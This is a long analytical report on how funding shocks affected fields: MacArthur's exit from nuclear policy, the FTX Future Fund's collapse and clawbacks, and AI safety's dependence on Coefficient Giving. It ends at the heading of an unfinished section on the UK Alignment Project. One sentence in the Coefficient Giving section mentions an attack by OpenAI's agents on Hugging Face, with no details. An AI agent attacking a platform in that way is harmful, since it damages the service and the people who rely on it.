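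Funders know about this problem. James McKeon of the Carnegie Corporation told Axios that every day without nuclear use could count as a success, but that Carnegie wanted to be more specific (*Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025). The usual measures are treaties, laws and changes in official policy, but these all depend on who is in power, so an election can make good work look like a failure or mediocre work look like a success.

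### Three years and $30 million

MacArthur left much more considerately than it might have done. It spent about $30 million on a final programme, made its last grants in 2022 and gave grantees until 2024 to finish their projects. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) shows where the money went:

| Purpose | Amount | Grantees |
|---|---|---|
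| Supporting established organisations | $12.8M | 10 |
| Bringing new people and groups into the field | $5.5M | 13 |
| Challenging the theory of nuclear deterrence | $4.3M | 5 |
| Reducing the security risks of expanding nuclear power | $3.1M | 5 |
| Other grants | about $4M | – |

Only about 43% of the money went to sustaining ten established organisations, whereas the Big Bet had supported 88 organisations. Most of the rest paid for new work in a field that was about to shrink. By contrast, Rockefeller's final grants in biology had mainly gone to groups and scientists it already knew well.

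The support for established organisations was flexible, so they could spend it on salaries or looking for new donors. *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, by Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who worked on the programme at MacArthur, reports that one grantee used its award to attract matching money from an individual donor. Another proposed an endowment to fund a nuclear policy fellowship permanently.

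An endowment could not have saved the whole field. A fund that gives away 5% of its assets each year would need $300 million, ten times what MacArthur spent on its exit, to replace $15 million a year.

### How much of the money came back

In 2022 Toma expected the field to lose only about $5 million a year after 2023, because Longview planned to give around $10 million. Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security* describes an earlier rough calculation that put the gap at over $7 million. But Longview's plan relied on the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed in November 2022, and its nuclear programme had only about $500,000 to give in 2023. Without Longview's $10 million, Toma's figures imply that the field would lose $15 million a year and be left with $32 million. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* gives a similar figure of about $30 million a year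 for the field's funding after MacArthur's withdrawal.

By mid-2024, nearly half of the ten established organisations had found some replacement money, though not necessarily enough. Most were worried about whether they could continue as before, and a couple said their organisation or the field was in crisis. These organisations had received the most help, so other former grantees may have done worse. The evaluation's summary includes no count of closures or lost jobs, so the damage is hard to measure.

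At least one of the groups that had warned about MacArthur's departure survived. In July 2021 Tierney appealed to supporters "with considerable urgency", but by early 2024 he described his organisation as very stable. It was still publishing in November 2026. The president of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which had received one of the larger final grants, said in 2024 that the departure was proving disruptive.

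The main attempt to rebuild came in April 2025, four years after the announcement. The Carnegie Corporation, by then the largest private funder, formed a consortium with Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025) gives the consortium's starting budget as up to $10.2 million over two years, including up to $4 million from Carnegie. That is about $5 million a year, a third of what MacArthur used to give by Toma's estimate. The increase in funding is smaller than that, since Carnegie and Longview were already funding the field.

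The consortium received nearly 500 applications in its first call and funded 12 of them with a total of $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Many people evidently wanted to do the work, although the call was open worldwide and many applicants may have had little experience of nuclear policy. The awards ranged from $190,000 to $680,000 and were for specific projects. Six established organisations had shared $9.2 million in MacArthur's first round of final grants. Only one of them, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, leads a consortium project, and it received the smallest award.

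Carnegie also announced grants on the same day, in *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded* (2026). Carnegie was helping to pay for eight of the consortium's 12 projects, so adding the two totals would probably count some money twice.

Government money has not filled the gap either. The NNSA (2025), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, renewed a five-year, $25 million grant to a group of universities and national laboratories led by the University of California, Berkeley. But this was the fourth such award, and it supports science and engineering. Experts who want to argue against a new warhead, or for a treaty the president dislikes, cannot count on government funding. Toma argues more generally that governments pursue narrow national security aims in nuclear policy and need a check on those aims.

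### Do closures make a field healthier?

Toma saw some benefit in the upheaval. She wrote that donors sometimes keep a favourite organisation on "philanthropic life-support", with enough money to survive but not to do its job well, and that some groups might do better to merge or close. Founders Pledge agreed that a shortage can force useful changes, because grantees looking for money will listen to a new funder.

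This argument assumes that the weakest work disappears first. But some of MacArthur's grantees reported that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were among the first to leave, because of poor working conditions and a lack of funding. The same people had led the field for decades, and newcomers found it hard to become established. Losing recent recruits does the most harm in a field that needs new ideas. If such departures were common, MacArthur's exit undid part of what its final $5.5 million for new people was meant to achieve.

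### Lessons for alignment's donors

Coefficient Giving now provides a larger share of AI safety donations than MacArthur provided of nuclear funding in an ordinary year. MacArthur's departure shows that the security of a field's funding depends on whether the donor's leaders still believe the work is worth more than the alternatives, as well as on the donor's wealth.

Alignment researchers have an advantage here, because they can test some methods within days and show a donor the scores. But better scores are like the early steps in MacArthur's plan, in that nobody has measured how much they reduce the chance of a catastrophe. An evaluator asked to find a clear path from today's grants to safe AI by 2030 might well report that there isn't one. A donor could guard against overreacting to such a report by deciding in advance what would make it change its approach and what would make it leave.

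Replacement funding needs checking just as carefully. Nuclear experts had reason to think that Longview would replace most of MacArthur's funding, but that plan relied on a single source of money. An alignment organisation with five funders may have the same problem if several of them depend on one donor's fortune.

MacArthur's staff concluded that a foundation should plan the end of a programme from the start and be clear about it with grantees. A laboratory would benefit most from a promise of a minimum period of notice, with enough flexible money to keep its researchers while it looks for another funder. MacArthur's three years' notice was generous by the standards of philanthropy, but the nuclear field needed four years to assemble a consortium that could replace a third of the lost funding.

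## The FTX Future Fund: a main donor disappears in a week

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and collapsed that November. Its grantees had no warning, whereas the nuclear field had three years to prepare for MacArthur's exit. For two years after the collapse, some grantees didn't know whether they would have to give the money back.

### Nine months of giving

The money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had set out at 20 to earn as much as he could and give it away. At its launch, the FTX Future Fund (2022) planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could distribute as much as $1 billion. Its team of four wanted to learn quickly which ways of giving would work on a large scale.

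In one experiment, the fund held an open call for three weeks. It received over 1,700 applications and supported 69, or 4%. The fund also gave more than 100 "regrantors" budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to award on their own judgment, and staff typically approved their choices within 72 hours. By the middle of the year, the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million and expected to make another $25 million worth soon. Of the 262, 76 were for AI, worth $20 million, and 60 of those came from regrantors.

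*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of the field's grant databases, estimates that the fund's AI safety grants had reached about $32 million by August. They included $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, which summarizes reporting by the New York Times, reports that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to AI organisations, but $500 million of that was an investment in Anthropic.

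In early November, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and FTX could not pay them. The Future Fund's team resigned in an open letter on November 10 (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). They wrote that they were "devastated" because the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

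### Promises, debts and clawbacks

Grantees still waiting for promised money had little to fall back on. The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica had been expecting $5 million over three years from the Bankman-Fried family's foundation for reporting on pandemics and other subjects (ProPublica, 2022). It decided to return the $1.6 million it had received, and the other $3.4 million never came.

Organisations that had already spent their grants could be in trouble too. Lightcone Infrastructure runs the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish and discuss their work. It had received around $4 million from FTX sources and spent nearly all of it by November. Lightcone ran out of money in early 2023 and stayed in the red until about the third quarter.

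The estate of a bankrupt company collects the company's assets and divides them among its creditors. Through clawback, it can also recover some payments the company made before it failed. *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation*, a post by Open Philanthropy's lawyer, described how this might affect grantees. A "preference claim" covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, which for FTX meant since about August 11, 2022. Some lawyers doubted that such claims would apply to grants. A "fraudulent conveyance claim" can reach back two years, and the estate can win one even if the recipient did nothing wrong and knew nothing about the fraud.

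The second kind of claim depends heavily on what the company got in return. Anthropic received far more FTX money than any charity, but it had given FTX shares in exchange. Anthropic kept the money, and the estate sold the shares for more than $880 million, which helped repay customers, according to Fortune (2025). A nonprofit that has spent a grant on salaries has nothing to sell, and the donor received only the research in return.

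The largest settlement with an identifiable link to AI safety involved Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities. They housed many organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* reports that the two charities paid the FTX estate $26.8 million, everything they had received from FTX in 2022. The American charity paid $22.5 million of this, according to court papers discussed in *Habryka's Quick takes*, a thread started by Lightcone's Oliver Habryka. In exchange, the estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019. Most of the American charity's FTX money had been meant for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview. Only about $750,000 had been meant for the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives small grants to alignment researchers, among others.

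The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, had received $1.25 million. ARC thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors, whatever the law required (*Funding from FTX*, 2022). It set the full amount aside and returned it in 2024, less legal and administrative costs. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers, also returned all its FTX money after a settlement. Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford would return all its FTX gifts, about $5.5 million, largely for pandemic research.

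Some cases were less friendly. The estate asked a court to subpoena the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that had received at least $6.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The center had declined a request for information about the payments. It received them between May and September 2022, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*. Lightcone says that it offered the estate a large part of its assets and that the estate refused without making a counter-offer.

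The FTX estate announced a procedure for voluntarily returning grants in December 2022, but *Process for Returning FTX Funds Announced* warned grantees to get a written release from further claims first. Without one, a charity could return its grant and still face a demand for the same money.

The estate's lawyers had a list of over 1,200 donations and started with the largest. By the spring of 2024 they had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to the bankruptcy examiner's report, which Molly's *FTX Examiner Report* quotes. They judged that the smallest donations would cost more to pursue than they would bring in, but grantees could not know the cut-off, and some who had received less than $50,000 got demand letters. The deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*.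 For a one-person project, two years of possible liability could easily do more damage than the eventual claim, because a careful grantee would leave the money unspent.

### Who filled the gap

ARC was lucky to have other supporters who were happy to replace the money. The month FTX failed, Open Philanthropy recommended a two-year, $1.25 million grant to ARC. The grant description doesn't mention FTX, but the amount is identical. Open Philanthropy also gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million that month, though it may have planned some of that before the collapse.

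Open Philanthropy also invited other stranded grantees to apply, but it paused most new commitments in its AI and biosecurity programmes. It warned that its standard for funding would have to rise, since it now had more projects to choose from and no additional money. When Lightcone asked for money to settle with the FTX estate, Open Philanthropy declined. The refusal was understandable, since the money would have gone to FTX's creditors and paid for no new work, but it left Lightcone to repay a grant it had already spent.

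The smallest grantees probably fared worst. About two-thirds of the Future Fund's regrants were for less than $50,000. Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant is about $257,000, which makes it poorly suited to taking over dozens of tiny projects. The Long-Term Future Fund, whose median AI safety grant is $25,000, was the natural replacement, but in 2023 it was itself short by roughly $450,000 a month. Nobody knows how many projects people cancelled, because projects that never started left no financial records.

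### Did the field recover?

By 2025 it had, if one looks only at total giving. Donors gave over $500 million to AI safety that year, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, many times what the Future Fund ever gave. The years in between are harder to judge. The amounts below come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, except for Open Philanthropy's $82 million in 2021 and the $168 million that Coefficient Giving reports for 2024:

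| Year | Recorded giving | What complicates the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $82M from Open Philanthropy for technical safety, plus nearly $20M in two cryptocurrency gifts to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Open Philanthropy counts a multi-year grant in the year it makes it, such as $11M over five years to one Berkeley centre |
| 2022 | $32M from the Future Fund by August, on top of other funders' giving | Grantees never received some of this, and returned some of the rest |
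| 2023 | $80M from three funders: Open Philanthropy ($46M), the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($30M) and the Long-Term Future Fund ($4M) | Part of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from Open Philanthropy |
| 2024 | $81M from the same three: $64M, $13M and $4M | Coefficient Giving reports committing $168M itself, including security and field-building |

Giving by the three main funders was therefore flat in the two years after the collapse. According to the survey, the field grew by an average of about $13 million a year, so the Future Fund's $32 million in six months equaled about two and a half years of growth.

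The funding sources counted in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* add up to $111 million for 2024. About a fifth of that came from three programmes that started after FTX failed: one at the US National Science Foundation, an industry safety fund and a round of grants from OpenAI. These programmes had their own priorities, and the OpenAI grants were a one-off from an effort whose team the company disbanded in 2024.

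*Historical EA funding data* (Jacco, 2025) combines the grant databases of several funders linked to effective altruism. In that data, giving to reduce catastrophic and long-term risks was 13% lower in 2024 than in 2022 after inflation. Jacco first concluded that giving was declining steadily across all causes, but withdrew that conclusion after adding funders that publish less about their grants. Open Philanthropy's grants suggested that funding for AI had risen while funding for other catastrophic risks had stayed about level. This surprised some readers because several well-known organisations working on those other risks had shrunk.

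The claim that the field recovered seems right for 2025 but doubtful for 2023 and 2024. It concerns money and barely covers the people who left in between. The recovery also made the field more dependent on its largest donor, Open Philanthropy, which provided 57% of the three funders' total in 2023 and 79% in 2024.

The Future Fund's plans are a poor measure of what the field lost. The fund had spoken of giving up to a billion dollars a year, but FTX owed its customers billions that it didn't have, so much of that money wasn't FTX's to give. Other organisations may still have hired people or skipped fundraising because they believed the figure.

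### What would have protected grantees

A grantee can protect itself against a broken promise by asking for the whole grant in advance. This works when a donor changes its mind or loses its fortune honestly, for example because AI share prices fall. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports the argument that nobody could reclaim gifts of legitimately earned shares after such a fall. Asking for the money in advance works much less well against fraud. If ProPublica had received all $5 million at the start, it would have had $5 million to give back. A donor that pays in advance also loses the returns on the money and the chance to stop supporting work that is going badly.

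Reserves help in both cases, but they need to be large. Suppose a laboratory spends $2 million a year, half of it from one fund that pays $1 million every January. The fund collapses in November, when the laboratory has spent most of that year's grant. The laboratory has to replace next January's $1 million and may have to return last January's. To cover both, it needs $2 million in the bank, a full year's spending. If every technical group had held a year's spending in 2025, a little over $200 million would have gone unspent, about as much as donors gave to technical work that year. Six months' spending is a more realistic target, which would at least give the laboratory time to find another donor or negotiate with the estate.

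Having several funders made ARC's decision "particularly straightforward", in its words. The drawback is mainly the staff time required, because each funder has its own forms, deadlines and reports, and a three-person group may not be able to spare anyone for this work. Even two funders may not be independent of each other. In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund got about 40% of its money from Open Philanthropy, so a group with grants from both was less protected than it seemed.

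Checks on donors would probably not have uncovered the fraud. Investors with their own money at stake had valued FTX at $32 billion, and a law firm that examined Effective Ventures' records found no evidence that anyone there had known about the fraud. Simple checks could still have raised doubts. When the Future Fund opened for applications, staff at the University of California, Irvine, wrote that state tax law and university policy required them to confirm the FTX Foundation's charitable status, and that they had been unable to do so. Another University of California campus asked twice, months apart, for basic details about the foundation. Such questions delay a grant, so a young nonprofit with only one offer has a strong reason not to ask them. A large funder could do the checks once and share the results, which would take each grantee almost no time or money.

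Effective Ventures' projects shared the same two charities, so a claim over one project's grant was a problem for all of them, and Effective Ventures had to reassure donors that new gifts would not pay for the settlement. It therefore decided to turn the projects into independent organisations, which it expected to take one to two years. Each then needs its own board, accounts and legal advice. That is a sensible expense for an organisation with dozens of staff, but a two-person research group may be better off staying with a host and asking to see how much of the host's income comes from one donor.

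## Coefficient Giving: one funder behind most of the field

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund left AI safety more dependent on Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion to the field in 2026, over half of what all donors are likely to give. Most of that money comes from one couple, and researchers the organisation turns down have few other funders to approach.

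### Whose money it is

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna give through the foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's staff find projects and recommend grants, and Good Ventures or another partner pays for them. For most of its history, Coefficient Giving worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to its *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Moskovitz and Tuna intend to give away the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes, and Coefficient Giving (2025) reports having helped them give over $4 billion so far.

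Coefficient Giving adopted its new name to attract other donors. Those donors provided more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion it directed in 2025, according to chief executive Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). But outside donors have mostly followed its advice on global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving still expected around $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures alone, so other donors have so far done little to reduce the AI programme's dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna.

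About half of Coefficient Giving's money now goes to AI. The organisation is on track to give $2 billion to all its causes in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). It chooses causes by how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little other donors spend on it, and how much additional money could achieve. When it funds work on lead poisoning, it can check its choices against the lead levels in people's blood. There is no similar way to measure a fall in the chance of an AI catastrophe, so its AI staff have to rely more on their own judgement.

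### How a grant gets approved

A grant usually starts with a staff member rather than an application. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the steps. The investigator talks to a possible grantee and writes a short case for a senior colleague. If the colleague agrees, the investigator studies the plan, its risks and how the group would use grants of different sizes. This typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the grantee's time, or four to six months for a complicated grant. Senior staff then decide, often within two weeks.

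Good Ventures or another partner does the legal checks and makes the final decision, but over 99.5% of the grants that reach this stage are funded, so an applicant's chances depend mostly on the investigator and one or two senior colleagues. In 2024, the median American nonprofit then waited 22 days for its money, and the median university outside the United States waited 76.

Coefficient Giving has long let staff act on their own convictions. *Our Grantmaking So Far* describes rules under which up to 40% of a programme officer's grants could be ones that had not persuaded senior staff, but that they might support if they knew more. Another 10% did not have to meet even that standard.

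In 2026 Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations and reduced the number of approvals each grant needs. A typical grant now needs active agreement from only one person besides the investigator. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, wanted to start an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million 12 days after its first conversation with him.

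### From $168 million to a billion

| Committed by Coefficient Giving | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168M | $351M | over $1B expected |
| Technical AI safety alone | $46M | $157M | not reported |
| Biosecurity | $30M | $65M | over $150M by September |

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than its total for all of 2025. Its leaders had not expected this. In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026 because staff would be busy helping to create organisations that could use more money later.

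Coefficient Giving wants the field to be ready for new donors, and it also cites the speed of AI progress as a reason for the increase. Many experts now expect AI capable of transforming society to arrive within a few years. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI work has come to a similar view after seeing AI agents write software and AI companies' revenues rise rapidly.

Staff had already changed their minds about technical research by the start of 2025. They had concluded that more capable models were making safety experiments easier, and that the field was short of money and people rather than promising ideas. They invited proposals on a list of research topics, simplified their approval and made more than 200 technical grants that year. The technical share of the AI total rose from about a quarter to nearly half.

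The grants have also grown. Coefficient Giving made most of its grants above $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks in 2026, including $160 million for Resolution. Redwood Research received $36 million in November 2025, according to Smith, and in 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million for Redwood's next two years. By then Redwood had become better known, after its chief scientist helped investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

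Epoch AI received $68 million over three years, more than double the total for the previous four years. It is roughly tripling its capacity and adding research on the economics of AI. That research may help governments and donors make better decisions, but it isn't alignment research. A large part of the billion dollars pays for supporting work like this.

Coefficient Giving now encourages its strongest grantees to ask for more, particularly for compute and higher salaries. It has to compete with AI companies even for its own staff, because some of the people it wants to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work there.

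### Are grantmakers scarcer than money?

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who runs one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, argued that the field had plenty of money but too few people to give it away. Dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety over the next several years, but only a handful of advisers could find and check projects. He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million, most of which would otherwise go unspent for another year. Coefficient Giving often hired fewer people than planned, and it had just extended a deadline because too few people had applied.

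The blogger Scott Alexander was not convinced, and named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million: METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour; Palisade Research, which demonstrates such behaviour to the public; MATS, which trains researchers; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which takes on temporary evaluators, sometimes including him, and directs millions of dollars after a month or two of their work. He argued that Coefficient Giving could copy this approach if it was good enough, and that otherwise the fund was doing harm and ought to stop.

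Muehlhauser replied that an organisation could be doing well and still be short of money for several reasons. They don't all point to a shortage of grantmakers:

| Why a good organisation may still need money | What is scarce |
|---|---|
| It wants a smaller share of its income to come from Coefficient Giving | Other donors' money |
| It could use more, but with less benefit than Coefficient Giving requires | Money that Good Ventures is willing to spend now |
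| It has found new uses for money since its last grant | Grantmakers' time |
| It is waiting for staff to consider a renewal | Grantmakers' time |

He said the Survival and Flourishing Fund responds to applications, while his own team increasingly looks for work nobody has proposed. Staff identify a gap, outline an organisation that could fill it and look for a founder, which takes far more time per dollar than judging an application. His team had closed an open call for proposals to free up time for this. He also disputed the idea that he needed only experienced people. Several successful grantmakers had joined straight from university, but he couldn't hire many more without managers to supervise them.

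Alexander seems right about established organisations. Giving each of his five another $10 million would cost $50 million, about 5% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026, and some quick top-ups would take little staff time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round recommended more than twice the maximum it had planned, which suggests that temporary evaluators can handle a sudden increase. Muehlhauser has the stronger argument on new organisations, because a committee that reads applications cannot fund a project that nobody has started.

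The months after the exchange suggest that procedure caused part of the shortage. Coefficient Giving did not have time to hire and train many new grantmakers between May and August, but it committed more in August than in all of 2025, so faster approvals and bigger grants must account for much of the difference. It will take years to find out whether the faster decisions are worse. Coefficient Giving still describes staff time as its main constraint.

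Founders may be scarcer than grantmakers. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* reports that perhaps most of the useful activities in the field have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders don't receive promising applications. The gaps include advocacy in neglected countries and software to protect AI models from theft. In *Project Tailwind* (2026), Coefficient Giving calls for people to start such projects and particularly hopes to attract staff from frontier AI companies.

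Whether funding is adequate therefore depends partly on who provides it. If a new donor promised Coefficient Giving another $100 million, much of it might sit unspent, but a laboratory that wants to rely less on Coefficient Giving could spend $1 million from the same donor at once. Independent money can therefore be scarce even when total funding is $1.5 billion or more. Small projects can also go unfunded, because a grantmaker who could give out $30 million in a year has little reason to spend days on a request for $30,000.

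Donors could get around the shortage by sharing evaluators. Lightcone Commons lets them rely on people with good track records, split the cost of a project and leave whenever they like. It has completed only one round, so there is little evidence yet of how well its choices turn out.

### When one funder is wrong

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it was late to expand its support for technical research because it was slow to act on the view that better AI had made this work more valuable. By late 2025 it was trying to catch up. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been supporting such research independently in the meantime, but that fund gave less than a twentieth as much to AI safety in 2025 as Coefficient Giving did. One funder's slowness would have mattered much less if there had been several funders of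 similar size.

The organisation's opinions also affect which approaches survive. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser argues that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks has come from dozens of people working quietly for years, and that public argument is a small part of the work. This may well be true, but a group that hopes to slow AI development through public pressure would need a donor who disagrees with him. Jaan Tallinn has funded some such groups.

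Berger has warned his staff against assuming that they have all the answers and treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". This is harder to avoid when the funder creates organisations itself. If grantmakers choose the problem, design the organisation and recruit its founder, the founder starts out with the funder's theory of what matters, and the new organisation may not add an independent view to the field.

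Grantees depend on the funder for future grants, so they have a reason not to tell it when they think it is wrong. Anonymous surveys only partly solve this, because a specific criticism often reveals which grant the critic is talking about. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* directs complaints about unethical conduct to an outside company that protects the sender's identity, but grantees who think a programme is badly designed have to raise it with the people who will decide on their next grant.

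It is hard to know how much criticism of Coefficient Giving goes unspoken. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, one of the few people in the field to attack it openly, told Moskovitz in 2024 that its decisions discouraged people from speaking and working freely. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had had a chilling effect and said he hadn't intended it. Others complain that the funder's views make it harder to campaign for strict AI laws, but they rarely give examples.

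The field's small size also creates conflicts of interest. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that its investigators are often closely tied to grantees and other funders, and requires each to keep a list of relationships and financial interests. Berger disclosed in his letter that his wife had joined MATS, one of the organisation's best-known grantees. Disclosure lets colleagues take such ties into account, but a group that suspects unfair treatment still has no second large funder to turn to.

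### Leaving an area

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas, including the welfare of insects, shrimp and wild animals, and research on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. These areas made up less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of any one programme. Its leaders felt stretched too thin by the number of subjects it had taken on. Good Ventures stressed that it had made the decision itself, without Open Philanthropy's staff.

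Moskovitz explained that money mattered less than the attention and political influence each unusual cause used up, and that he had to be ready to defend each one. These burdens fall on the donor personally, so an adviser with an excellent case for a project may still be unable to fund it. Open Philanthropy called the field's heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk.

The funding was less than 5% of Good Ventures' giving, but it was a large sum for some recipients. It had paid for much of the work of Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, over the previous 18 months. *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* reports that another foundation agreed to support the nonprofit's insect work through 2026, while other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. By October 2025 Good Ventures was willing to support research on digital minds again and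 to consider more conservative groups working on AI policy. But renewed funding alone can't restart a research team that has broken up in the meantime.

Programmes can also end because they take too much staff effort. According to *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group*, Open Philanthropy decided to move its funding for student groups elsewhere because staff found it unusually demanding and Good Ventures wanted to concentrate on fewer things. Student groups cost little compared with a research laboratory, but some of the field's researchers start out in them.

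Coefficient Giving has asked other donors to join the field partly because of these limits. It estimates that the projects it recommends to them are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. Coefficient Giving has an incentive to be optimistic because it is looking for donors to advise, and outsiders cannot check the estimate. The reasoning is plausible, though, since outside donors can pay for good projects that Good Ventures has declined.

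Many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. If a laboratory accepts one dollar from Good Ventures for each dollar from elsewhere, a new donor's $500,000 lets it accept another $500,000 from Good Ventures and grow by $1 million. This is a form of crowding in. But if the new donor leaves and the laboratory keeps to its rule, it loses the whole $1 million.

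### What a dominant funder does well

A group that had to persuade ten donors could not have raised $10 million in 12 days. A large funder can also fund a project from its first experiment to maturity. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a side project by some students connected with Stanford. The project became MATS, which had five fellows in its first cohort and now takes around 100 at a time. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

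Berger told Smith that Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy. That is probably right, but it only supports having donors, since five medium-sized ones might also have funded Redwood. The case for a single large donor depends on what it would do better than smaller ones.

Expertise is one advantage of a large funder. Manifund counted roughly 110 full-time staff at eleven AI safety funders in mid-2026, 70 of them at Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, and its staff have unpublished knowledge of grantees. A donor with two employees would struggle to judge an unfamiliar research proposal as well. But the organisation can lose expertise when staff leave. Three of its most experienced thinkers on AI strategy left in 2025, and Berger wrote in early 2026 that he might need to rebuild a research team.

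Having one main funder also makes coordination easier, because someone who sees most of the field's proposals can notice when four groups are building the same test and nobody is working on a neighbouring problem. A funder that provides most of the money is also less tempted to hold back and rely on other donors, since it can't expect them to make up the difference. Separate donors could get some of these benefits by sharing their assessments. Muehlhauser's reply to Alexander suggests that an easy start would be to tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which applicants Coefficient Giving had rejected and which were still in its queue.

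### If Coefficient Giving halved its giving

In the early 2020s, Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by half and then recovered half of the loss, as it reported at the time. Another fall could coincide with trouble for other funders. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of both Moskovitz's and Tallinn's wealth depends on AI.

Take a laboratory with a budget of $4 million a year, of which $2.4 million comes from Coefficient Giving and $1.6 million from other donors. Its 60% dependence is close to the field's as a whole. What it loses depends on how the cut is shared out and how the other donors react:

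| What happens | From Coefficient Giving | From others | Budget lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every grantee's money halves, and others replace half of the loss | $1.2M | $2.2M | 15% |
| Every grantee's money halves, and others do nothing | $1.2M | $1.6M | 30% |
| Every grantee's money halves, and others withdraw 44 cents for each dollar lost | $1.2M | $1.1M | 43% |
| The laboratory's grant ends without renewal, and others do nothing | $0 | $1.6M | 60% |

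The first row assumes that other donors behave like Bob, who replaced half of what Ann had given. Doing this across the whole field would be difficult. Halving a billion dollars removes $500 million, and to replace $250 million of that, the other funders together would have to raise their 2026 giving by 30% to 53%. The third row uses the reaction of the energy companies that Mansfield and Switzer studied.

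A funder would also be unlikely to cut evenly, because it would presumably honour its existing promises first. For example, a funder that pays out $600 million a year might owe $240 million of that in instalments on grants it has already announced. If it cut its payments to $300 million, $60 million would remain for renewals and new projects, instead of $360 million. A laboratory in the first year of a three-year grant would be largely unaffected, but one whose grant was about to end would be competing for a sixth of the usual money, probably against better-known groups.

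Suppose the laboratory is in the second row and has lost $1.2 million. If it spends half its budget on compute, it could keep all its researchers by cutting compute spending from $2 million to $800,000. They would run fewer experiments, but the laboratory could buy more compute as soon as it found another donor, while researchers it dismissed might never return. With six months' spending, or $2 million, in reserve, it could avoid cuts for 20 months, or for ten months if it lost the whole grant.

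Coefficient Giving's terms can make such a reserve hard to build. A grantee with project funding has to return whatever it hasn't spent or formally committed by the end date, unless it gets an extension. Overheads, which might otherwise help pay for a reserve, usually can't exceed 15% of direct costs at a nonprofit or 10% at a university. General support grants have no rule about returning unspent money, so a laboratory worried about a cut should ask for one while the funder is still expanding.

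## The UK Alignment Project and Resolution: public and donated money in one field

Resolution, an alignment organisation, won a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving in July 2026. Three of its seven founders came from the British government's AI Security Institute, whose alignment team ran the Alignment Project, a fund that pools money from governments, donors and companies. The institute had planned a second round of the fund for summer 2026, but now thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

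### Sixty projects

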